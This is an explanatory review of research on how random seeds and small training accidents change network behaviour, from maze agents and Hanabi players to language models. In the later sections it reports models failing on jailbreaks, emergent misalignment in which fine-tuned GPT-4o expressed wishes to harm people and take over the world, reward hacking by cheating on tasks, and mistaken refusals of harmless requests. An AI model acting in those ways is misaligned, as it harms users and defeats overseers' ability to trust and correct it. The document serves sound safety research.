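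The BERT copies fell into clusters, but the clusters explain only part of the spread. Within the larger cluster, scores on those sentences still had a standard deviation of 11 points. Cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance, calculated from the cluster sizes, averages and standard deviations. Juneja and colleagues note that copies near the edge of the larger cluster behaved somewhat more like those in the smaller one.

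The clusters also depended on the model, the training procedure and the task. RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design but longer pretraining, did better on the same sentences and showed no clear clusters. Training BERT's new classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the separation between clusters. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one of the 48 copies stood apart from the rest.

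### What an average over seeds describes

The average score across runs may not describe any of the networks. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds on the question task with a mixture that mostly encouraged the hierarchical rule. The three-layer networks' scores clustered around 70%, so 70% describes a typical one. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. If seven in ten had scored 100% and the rest 0%, the average would also have been 70%, but no network would have scored near that. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied.

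Of Yang and Park's 278 city networks, 216 scored no higher than about 20% on the test that mixed the two groups of cities, a level that networks could reach without learning how the groups relate. The other 62 ranged up toward 50%, with fewer networks at each higher score and no second peak. Here the seed seems to have affected how much of the geometry a network captured.

Looking inside the networks can help show whether a difference in scores reflects a difference in method. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 numbers. They kept the data order fixed and varied only the starting weights. After training, all the networks sorted such lists perfectly. When they disabled the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly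 and the others almost always failed. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

A probable reason is that longer lists contain more numbers that are close together. Networks that relied on one layer failed even on short lists that contained runs of consecutive numbers, but such lists almost never came up in training. On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, networks that used one layer did better on long lists. On a third task, making change with coins, the differences between networks were more continuous.

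Internal differences also need careful interpretation, because two networks can carry out the same method with different weights. Gatmiry and colleagues mention a dispute over this in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Some researchers reported finding two algorithms in these networks, but later work argued that some of the apparent differences were between versions of one algorithm. The sorting case is stronger because the networks that differ internally also differ in what they can do.

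Gatmiry and colleagues also found that small changes in the scale of the starting weights shifted the odds that a network would use both layers. With both layers' weights drawn at a scale of 0.010, 26 of 100 seeds produced a network that did. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to all 100, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. The size of the network and the range of numbers to be sorted also affected the odds. The task and the loss were the same at all three starting scales, so the agreement among the 100 runs came from a shared bias in the starting weights.

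## Can the seed alone decide which goal a reward-trained agent pursues?

The networks that checked brackets or sorted numbers followed different rules, but a rule for labeling a string is not much like a goal. Agents trained by reinforcement learning come closer to having goals, because they take many steps toward something and adjust to their surroundings on the way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

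### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

In one of the researchers' experiments, an agent learned to run right instead of seeking a coin. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not heading for the wall either. In a maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

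An adaptive explanation fits the keys well, since picking up every key helped while keys were scarce. Shared bias fits the coin better, because running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues think running right was easier to learn. Such a bias can persist despite some selection against it. When the goal in the maze appeared at random within a small region near the corner, agents still navigated by location until the region became quite large. In the coin game, though, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it.

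In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on location. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds, so chance seems to have had little effect on it.

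### A hundred agents in the same maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked at the yellow-line agent more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only a fifth of the time. Because an agent can hardly prefer a red line it cannot see, they built a simpler maze without this flaw. Training took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

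The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent then ran through the same 1,000 new mazes. Its preference for an object is the share of mazes in which it reached that object first. The average number of steps shows whether it can still find its way, since trained agents needed about 4 steps and randomly moving ones 96. Agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first 80% of the time counts as a full preference. With 1,000 mazes per agent, test noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between 80% and 50% is too large to be noise.

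When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and remained capable, much as Langosco and colleagues had found. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When the same agents chose between a green line and the gem, many went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Most of this difference had not shown up in the test with the red line, so agents that behave consistently across seeds in one test have not necessarily learned the same thing.

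### Seeing yellow as red plus green

The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that agents come to rely on one channel or another, and that which one is arbitrary. To test this, they trained 100 new agents in mazes with a plain black background. The table shows which objects an agent could see in those mazes if it relied entirely on one channel.

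| Choice | Visible through red | Visible through green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line or green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

An agent that relied on green would choose the yellow gem over the red line because it could not see the line, so it would seem to care more about color than shape. If offered a green line and the gem, the same agent would see both and might choose the line for its familiar shape. It would then seem to care more about shape.

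The results partly fit this explanation. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as if they used both channels. Those that favored the green line also tended to choose the gem over the red line. Preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variance in preference for the gem. Test noise is too small to explain much of the rest, so either the agents had learned something besides a channel or the relationship is not linear. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests that it had also learned about shape.

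Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical, so all the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. The agents split about evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why. They suggest that some of these agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. That might also keep an agent away from a yellow line, which is partly green.

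Both shared bias and chance contribute to these preferences. The near-agreement on the gem in the first test seems to come largely from the background textures, whose colors were unevenly spread over the three channels. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike. Selection may also have contributed, though nobody measured this. A line stands out better in some channels against certain textures, so an agent using a clearer channel would find the line sooner and earn more reward. On a black background, a yellow line is equally bright in red and green, so favoring either channel would earn little extra reward, and which one an agent relied on was mostly an accident of the seed.

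### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another had no color preference and was highly capable in every test. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

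A search of 512 agents on many measures will find some extremes. Agent-439's preference is not a fluke of the test, because each choice was tested on 1,000 mazes, but it is hard to estimate how rare such a preference is. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a developer who trained ten agents would have a 2% chance of seeing one like it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a trained model's behavior may no longer hold if developers retrain the model with a new seed.

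### Incompatible conventions in Hanabi

It takes an argument to show that two solutions earned equal reward in the maze, but the rules of some games guarantee it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that trained by playing with themselves settled on a 1-point lever and always matched, but agents from separate runs failed to coordinate when paired. Two players who each pick one of the nine levers at random average only 0.11 points, so agents that had not trained together would do better if both chose the 0.9 lever.

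Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about color or rank and try to play the cards in the right order for up to 25 points. During training, agents can agree on private meanings for hints. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted at the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

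Hu and colleagues' agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs. This comparison overstates the effect of the seed, since the agents also had four different network designs. In another set, where only the seed differed, one agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with the others. That gap may understate the effect, because Hu and colleagues had picked the agent for playing well with others.

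Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They trained agents with the same network design but varied the seed and the size of an entropy bonus, a training term that encourages an agent to keep its choices random. After training, the agents always played their most probable action.

| Players | Small bonus: same run | Small bonus: different runs | Large bonus: same run | Large bonus: different runs |
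|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With a small bonus, teams of four or five players drawn from different runs scored almost nothing, although every run had produced excellent players. Each setting had only four or five seeds, but the differences were very large. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) also found a sharp drop in scores among ten standard agents in a smaller version of Hanabi.

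Hanabi also allows an unusually strong argument for chance. Swapping the colors throughout the game changes neither the rules nor the score, so any convention that gives blue a special meaning has a counterpart that gives red the same meaning and earns exactly as much. Selection therefore cannot favor either convention, and neither can shared bias if the network's design and starting weights treat all colors alike. In that case, only chance events in the training run can determine which of the two the agents learn.

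Hu and colleagues used this symmetry to design a remedy called Other-Play. In each training game, the agents see the colors under different random relabelings, so they can't rely on a private meaning for blue. Training maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ, where J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies. The average score for agents paired across runs rose from 2.52 to 15.32. Agents can still settle on other arbitrary conventions, such as using every color hint to mean "play your fifth card". In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with agents from other runs.

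Some conventions have no exactly equivalent alternative. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to hint at a card's rank when they want their partner to play it. The researchers expected a similar color-based convention to be possible, but agents rarely learned one without extra reward for color hints. This shared preference for rank suggests a common bias or a small, unmeasured advantage in score.

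The large entropy bonus removed most of the differences between runs without favoring any color. Forkel and colleagues prove that a strong enough bonus leads training to the same strategy from every starting point, in an idealized setting with exact, infinitely small updates. They withdrew a stronger version of the theorem, which covered noisy updates, after finding a mistake in the proof. The method failed in Yokai, another cooperative game, where the bonus had to be so large that agents could no longer learn to play well. How much the seed matters therefore depends on how developers train an agent as well as on what they reward.

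### AlphaZero's answer to the Ruy Lopez

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, also learned by playing itself, without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez opening. After White's third move, Black has two main replies, moving a knight (the Berlin defense) or pushing the pawn at the edge of the board. Two runs gave the Berlin defense a probability of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%.

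These figures are the network's first guesses, before the program searches ahead, so the moves it finally plays could differ. McGrath and colleagues see no major difference between the replies in chess theory, but this is a judgment, unlike the equality between Hanabi colors, which follows from the rules. Human experts long considered the Berlin defense slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, one of the study's authors, championed it at the top level. Still, if one reply had won noticeably more often, the runs would probably have agreed on it. How a slight early lead for one move becomes a preference of about 90% depends on the dynamics of training.

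AlphaZero's runs were much alike on matters that affect a game's result more. Its networks began by giving every first move about the same probability and soon favored standard openings. McGrath and colleagues also tracked how well they could read human chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, from the network's internal activity, and these concepts developed in a very similar way in a second run. Chance seems to have had more influence on choices that made less difference to winning.

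AlphaZero's openings and the Hanabi conventions are ways of pursuing a goal that all the runs share, which is winning in AlphaZero and scoring in Hanabi. The maze agents are more direct evidence about goals, because the seed changed which object an agent went for.

### Can a choice test identify a goal?

The maze agents are small networks, and their goals are summaries of which object they reach first. An agent that reaches the gem because it cannot see the line has not chosen between them. Langosco and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which compares how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some reward and by a fixed program without a goal. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that headed for the wrong square, and 0.07 to one that had memorized a route. The test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation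 quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

A trained system may not have one consistent goal. The coin agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the final wall, but the chosen actions took the agent straight through it.

In a choice test, an agent that lacks skill can also look like one with a different goal. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports on 20 agents that differed only in the seed and were supposed to reach the goals they were given. One succeeded 39% of the time in training and 67% in the final evaluation, while another went from 41% to 26%. The seed changed how competent these agents were, and nothing suggests that the weaker ones were pursuing a different goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could tell lack of skill from a different goal because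 they counted steps as well as choices.

Later work has tried to predict agents' choices from their training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of various colors and shapes, some of them in two stages with different goals. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. For agents trained without distracting objects, they gave each object a value v and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

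1/(1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B))).

The fitted model correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used for fitting. The agents' choices were therefore fairly coherent, although training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

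Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history alone. It did well on histories it had not been fitted to, which would be unlikely if the seed determined most of the outcome. Developers can reduce the ambiguity in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents pursued the intended goal more reliably when training concentrated on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score.

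Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how often a new seed would change its preferences. Their two-stage agents without distractors all started from the same 12 first-stage agents, eight from each. An accident in one of those 12 runs could have affected all eight agents trained from it and looked like a regular effect of the first goal.

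## Does the seed change how language models refuse or misbehave?

Maze agents and Hanabi players are small networks trained for one task. Language models learn from so much text that the random starting weights and data order might be expected to have little effect. Models trained with different seeds do mostly perform alike on ordinary tests of ability, but they differ more in how they refuse or misbehave.

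### Ordinary test scores

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine pretraining runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same collection of English documents, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The seed changed the starting weights and how documents were grouped into batches. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language modeling is "largely stable".

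In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the loss suddenly jumped during training and final accuracy was unusually low. Statistics of their weights became abnormal long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably. Yang and Park's larger Pythia models came from the same ten runs, so failed pretraining may explain part of the wide range they found.

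Similar accuracy also hid a fair amount of disagreement about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If a test has four equally popular options, that means the same answer on 62.5% of questions.

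*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the seeds at each size. Early in training, while the models were learning how common each word is, their predictions grew more alike. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions moved apart as the models began to use context, although every model's loss kept falling. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare words, the models' predictions differed more after training than before it.

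Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, keeping the data order fixed and changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, the finished models averaged 70.08% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On a set of hard science questions, they averaged 39.71% with a standard deviation of 0.87 points.

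Madaan and colleagues note that the spread across seeds was generally well below the 95% confidence interval for one model's score. That interval is too wide for this comparison, because it extends about two standard errors to each side, while independent errors can account for a spread of at most one. The spread was less than one standard error on nine of the 14 scores and about one and a half standard errors on three others (BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and the standard form of MMLU). There may be some real differences between seeds on those three, although these models barely beat guessing on MMLU and solved under 2% of the MATH problems.

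Even small differences between seeds matter when the effect being studied is small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without a brief first stage on artificial data. The extra stage raised the average test score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with all three seeds. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either harm or benefit.

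### Refusals after the same safety training

All of these are base models, which only continue text. Developers turn them into assistants through post-training, which includes examples of refusing harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether two pretraining runs on the same data lead to the same refusals after the same safety training. (A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals.)

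Chang and colleagues started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, using three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a selection of text with its own sources and filtering. They ran the same post-training on each model twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge whether each response was a refusal. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates, one for each request.

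With only 20 responses per request, the profiles of even two identical models would not match perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore divided each correlation r by √(ρₐρᵦ), where ρₐ and ρᵦ measure how reliably each model's responses reproduce its own profile. The table gives the corrected averages, with a separate column for the data recipe they studied most closely.

| What two models have in common | All 25 recipes | Main recipe |
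|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The pretraining seed and data, in separate runs | not tested | 0.844 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | not reported |

In all 25 data recipes, copies of one pretraining run agreed more closely than separate runs on the same data. If the influences on a profile add up, the averages across all recipes imply that 78% of the variation between requests is common to every model. The pretraining run accounts for another 17%, the data recipe for 3% and the order of the post-training examples for under 2%. The common part is expected, because the models share a design and their safety training, and some requests are hard for any of them to refuse.

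Data had much more influence on how often a model failed to refuse. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. The two results are compatible because a correlation ignores the overall level, so one model can fail twice as often as another even if both fail most often on the same requests.

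A model's refusals depend on the particular training run, even when the seed stays the same. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. The three runs' profiles correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for copies of a single run. Runs that shared only the starting weights, or only the data order, agreed no more than runs that shared neither. Small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic are evidently enough to change the result.

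This result held up in several checks. A similar gap between copies of a run and separate runs appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and again when Chang and colleagues used different safety examples in fine-tuning. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. With their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher between copies of a run than between separate runs, compared with 0.203 higher with the classifier's labels. The interval around the human figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excludes zero. The classifier does miss many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%.

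Even so, most of a model's weaknesses carry over to a new run on the same data. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of requests on which a model failed most often and tested another model on them. A copy of the same pretraining run failed 99.4% as often, and a separate run on the same data failed 93.1% as often. Matching each model to the most similar profile still identified the right pretraining run among 75 every time, but it identified the right data recipe for only 24 of 50 models.

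Comparing two data recipes using one model of each can easily give the wrong answer about which is safer. A one-model estimate of a recipe's average non-refusal rate has a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between the recipes' averages. Single-model comparisons put two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Averaging three pretraining runs of each recipe would reduce the standard error to 1.99 points.

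### Changes that appear only after more training

Two models can also differ in a hidden way because of their training histories. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one partly trained 1-billion-parameter model into six branches. Each branch trained on a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training up to then. All six then received the same fine-tuning on instructions and refusals.

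At that point, a branch that had ended on safety-related text and one ending on web text scored within about a point of each other on refusal, ability and following instructions. Lu and colleagues then trained both on pairs of better and worse answers, a common last step in post-training. The web branch's refusal score fell by 32.2 points and the safety branch's by 24.0, with standard deviations across three seeds of only 0.8 and 0.1 points. A similar gap appeared when the last step was reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems.

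The results from the three seeds make luck an unlikely explanation for the gap between the two finished models. However, the seeds varied only the stages after pretraining, so an accident late in a branch's pretraining could have affected all three. The remaining four branches count against such an accident, since they gained little or no protection. The effect also recurred in a Pythia model, and it appeared only when the safety text came last.

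Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by an amount that depends on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on two sets of ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination. In every case, the models complied with more of 440 unsafe requests than before. In the most extreme case, the share of requests they complied with ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Independent errors alone would typically spread the five scores over at most about five percentage points, so the seed probably had some real effect. This case exaggerates that effect, however, because it was picked for being extreme.

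The increase itself did not depend on the seed. Fraser and colleagues attributed it mainly to the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning one of the models on its own answers to the same questions did much less harm.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of refusal training for a model with 8 billion parameters. At matched points in training, the rate of refusing political requests differed between seeds by at most 4.1 percentage points. The rate of mistakenly refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points.

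### Emergent misalignment

Refusal rates are weak evidence of whether a model has picked up a general disposition. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, is closer to a test of that. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world. A model could fit the training examples by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming malicious more generally, and chance might determine which it learns.

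In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on insecure code and others on secure code, and planned to use two seeds per model. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, so a positive number means insecure code made the model less aligned.

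Only two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, while three showed one with a single seed and six with neither. The remaining model had a result for just one seed, which showed no effect. The table lists the five models that showed an effect and one of the six that Schreiber and Goldstein classed as unaffected. They tested saved versions throughout the 40 steps of fine-tuning, and the last column gives the latest step at which a seed that ended with an effect did not yet show it.

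| Model | Billions of parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Last step without an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 | +4.42 | 8 (both seeds) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 | +1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (not significant) | +2.06 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (not significant) | +2.29 | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (not significant) | +1.00 | 32 |
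| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (not significant) | −0.37 | none |

The seed mattered less than the headline result of two consistent models in 12 suggests. In the three models with mixed results, both seeds moved the score in the same direction. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the seeds differed by 0.95, but the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 1.4 for that difference. One seed's result was significant and the other's was not, but this is weak evidence that the two copies had learned different things.

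The results may also be mixed because the seed affected when some models became misaligned more than whether they would. In the two consistent models, misalignment appeared well before the end of fine-tuning. In the other three, it appeared only within the last 12 steps, so a copy that changed slightly more slowly could have finished fine-tuning before the effect became detectable.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is the best candidate for a real difference between seeds. Its two effects had opposite signs and, judging from the p-values, were about 2.8 standard errors apart. But both effects were small on a ten-point scale, and one such gap among 11 pairs is not very surprising.

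Model size and training material predicted misalignment better than the seed did. Misalignment increased with model size (correlation 0.67), though Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this could reflect the two largest models or differences between model families. When they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. This generalization is less surprising because the test includes questions about human safety.

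OpenAI's experiments also show broad agreement across seeds. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, using three seeds for each dataset. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and the corresponding good advice did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

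A direct search for a better-behaved solution also failed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, repeatedly fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying the schedule that sets how far the weights move at each step so that some runs might settle on a different solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Such a pair would show that a model can learn the narrow task just as well while becoming less misaligned.

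The largest gap Zhang and colleagues found between runs shrank steadily as they tested the runs on more questions, so most of it was noise. They say the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are equally misaligned. They varied schedules rather than seeds, and used one model and one dataset for this search, so they could have missed a rare alternative. Still, if good and bad solutions were equally easy to reach, some of these runs should have been clearly less misaligned than others. In earlier work they cite, broad misalignment was easier to learn than a narrow version, which would bias all the runs toward it.

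Seemingly trivial features of the data can also change the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when researchers kept the content of the examples but changed the format from requests for advice to coding, or the reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the training text. Two research groups with apparently similar data could therefore get opposite results for reasons other than chance. Training several times on each group's exact data would show whether the data caused the difference.

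### New seeds in reinforcement learning

Few studies of misbehavior repeat reinforcement learning often enough to compare whole runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) did so for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating on its task, with four or five runs per condition. It calculated its main error bars from all the evaluation scores in a condition pooled together. Because this can understate the variation between runs, it also analyzed the results using a single score for each run.

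That analysis used a permutation test, which checks how often randomly reassigning runs to conditions would produce a difference as large as the real one. There are 252 ways to assign ten runs to two conditions of five. Only two of these separate the five highest scores from the five lowest, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The models first trained on synthetic documents reached this minimum against both comparison groups, so their scores did not overlap with either group's. Chance differences between runs are therefore a poor explanation of that result.

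With only two or three runs in each condition, this test cannot reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. The smallest possible p-value is 0.10 with three runs per condition and 0.33 with two.

Success at the rewarded task tends to vary little across seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to carry out machine learning projects, running the training from the same starting model with three seeds. The three runs succeeded on 46.8% to 48.8% of familiar kinds of task and 42% to 44% of unfamiliar ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained programming models of two sizes three times each. Success rates had standard deviations of at most about half a point at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion.

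A trait that the reward does not target can vary much more between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. Three runs with the same reward for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while three rewarded for faithful reasoning scored between +0.063 and +0.110. Anyone with only one run of each kind could have concluded that rewarding faithfulness helped a great deal, slightly or not at all. AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez, which mattered little for winning, also varied between runs.

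### How few runs exist at the largest sizes

Fine-tuning can be repeated on very large models because it takes comparatively little compute, but Schreiber and Goldstein still had only two seeds for the model with 671 billion parameters. *SHARD* (2026) reports that retraining all seven of its models with several seeds would have taken more compute than was available. It instead drew several responses from each of two finished models, which measures randomness in a model's answers but not differences between training runs.

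Pretraining takes far more compute to repeat. Chang and colleagues put each of Madaan's ten runs at about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip. A two-month run on 100,000 faster chips would use nearly 10,000 times as many chip-hours. None of the studies described here repeats pretraining for models above 7 billion parameters, and the ten models of that size had no safety training. The largest direct test of how chance in pretraining affects refusals is therefore Chang and colleagues' set of models with 1 billion parameters.

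The evidence does not show whether larger models would differ less across seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found more convergence in larger models, and the larger programming models also varied less. But the gap in refusal profiles was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These values are too few and too uneven to extrapolate to a model hundreds of times larger. Emergent misalignment was strongest in the largest models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

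Developers of large models can more easily afford to repeat post-training than pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' models, repeating only post-training would have missed most of the variation in which requests a model refuses, because models from the same pretraining run refused nearly the same requests. It would have captured more of the variation in the overall refusal rate, because the post-training seed accounted for more of it. The relative effect of the two seeds also depends on the behavior. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed ordinary task answers more than a new pretraining seed did.

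## How does training turn small accidents into lasting differences?

When Chang and colleagues pretrained a language model again from the same seed, tiny differences in chip arithmetic were enough to change which requests it refused. Something in training must amplify these differences. Early in training, networks are so sensitive that almost any disturbance can lead to a different solution. Reinforcement learning can also amplify small differences, because a behavior that happens to be common early on is reinforced more often than equally good alternatives.

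Two training runs can differ from the outset because of their starting weights, or from the first step because of their data order, since each batch produces a slightly different adjustment. Rounding introduces the smallest differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. Chips that carry out thousands of additions at once may not always combine them in the same order.

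### One changed weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small a disturbance is enough to cause a lasting difference. They trained an image classifier partway, copied it, altered the copy's weights slightly and trained both networks to the end. Both received the same batches in the same order, and the researchers removed all hardware noise, so the networks differed only by the alteration. They then measured the barrier between the finished networks, which is the rise in loss between their two sets of weights. Juneja and colleagues had used the same measure to group the BERT copies.

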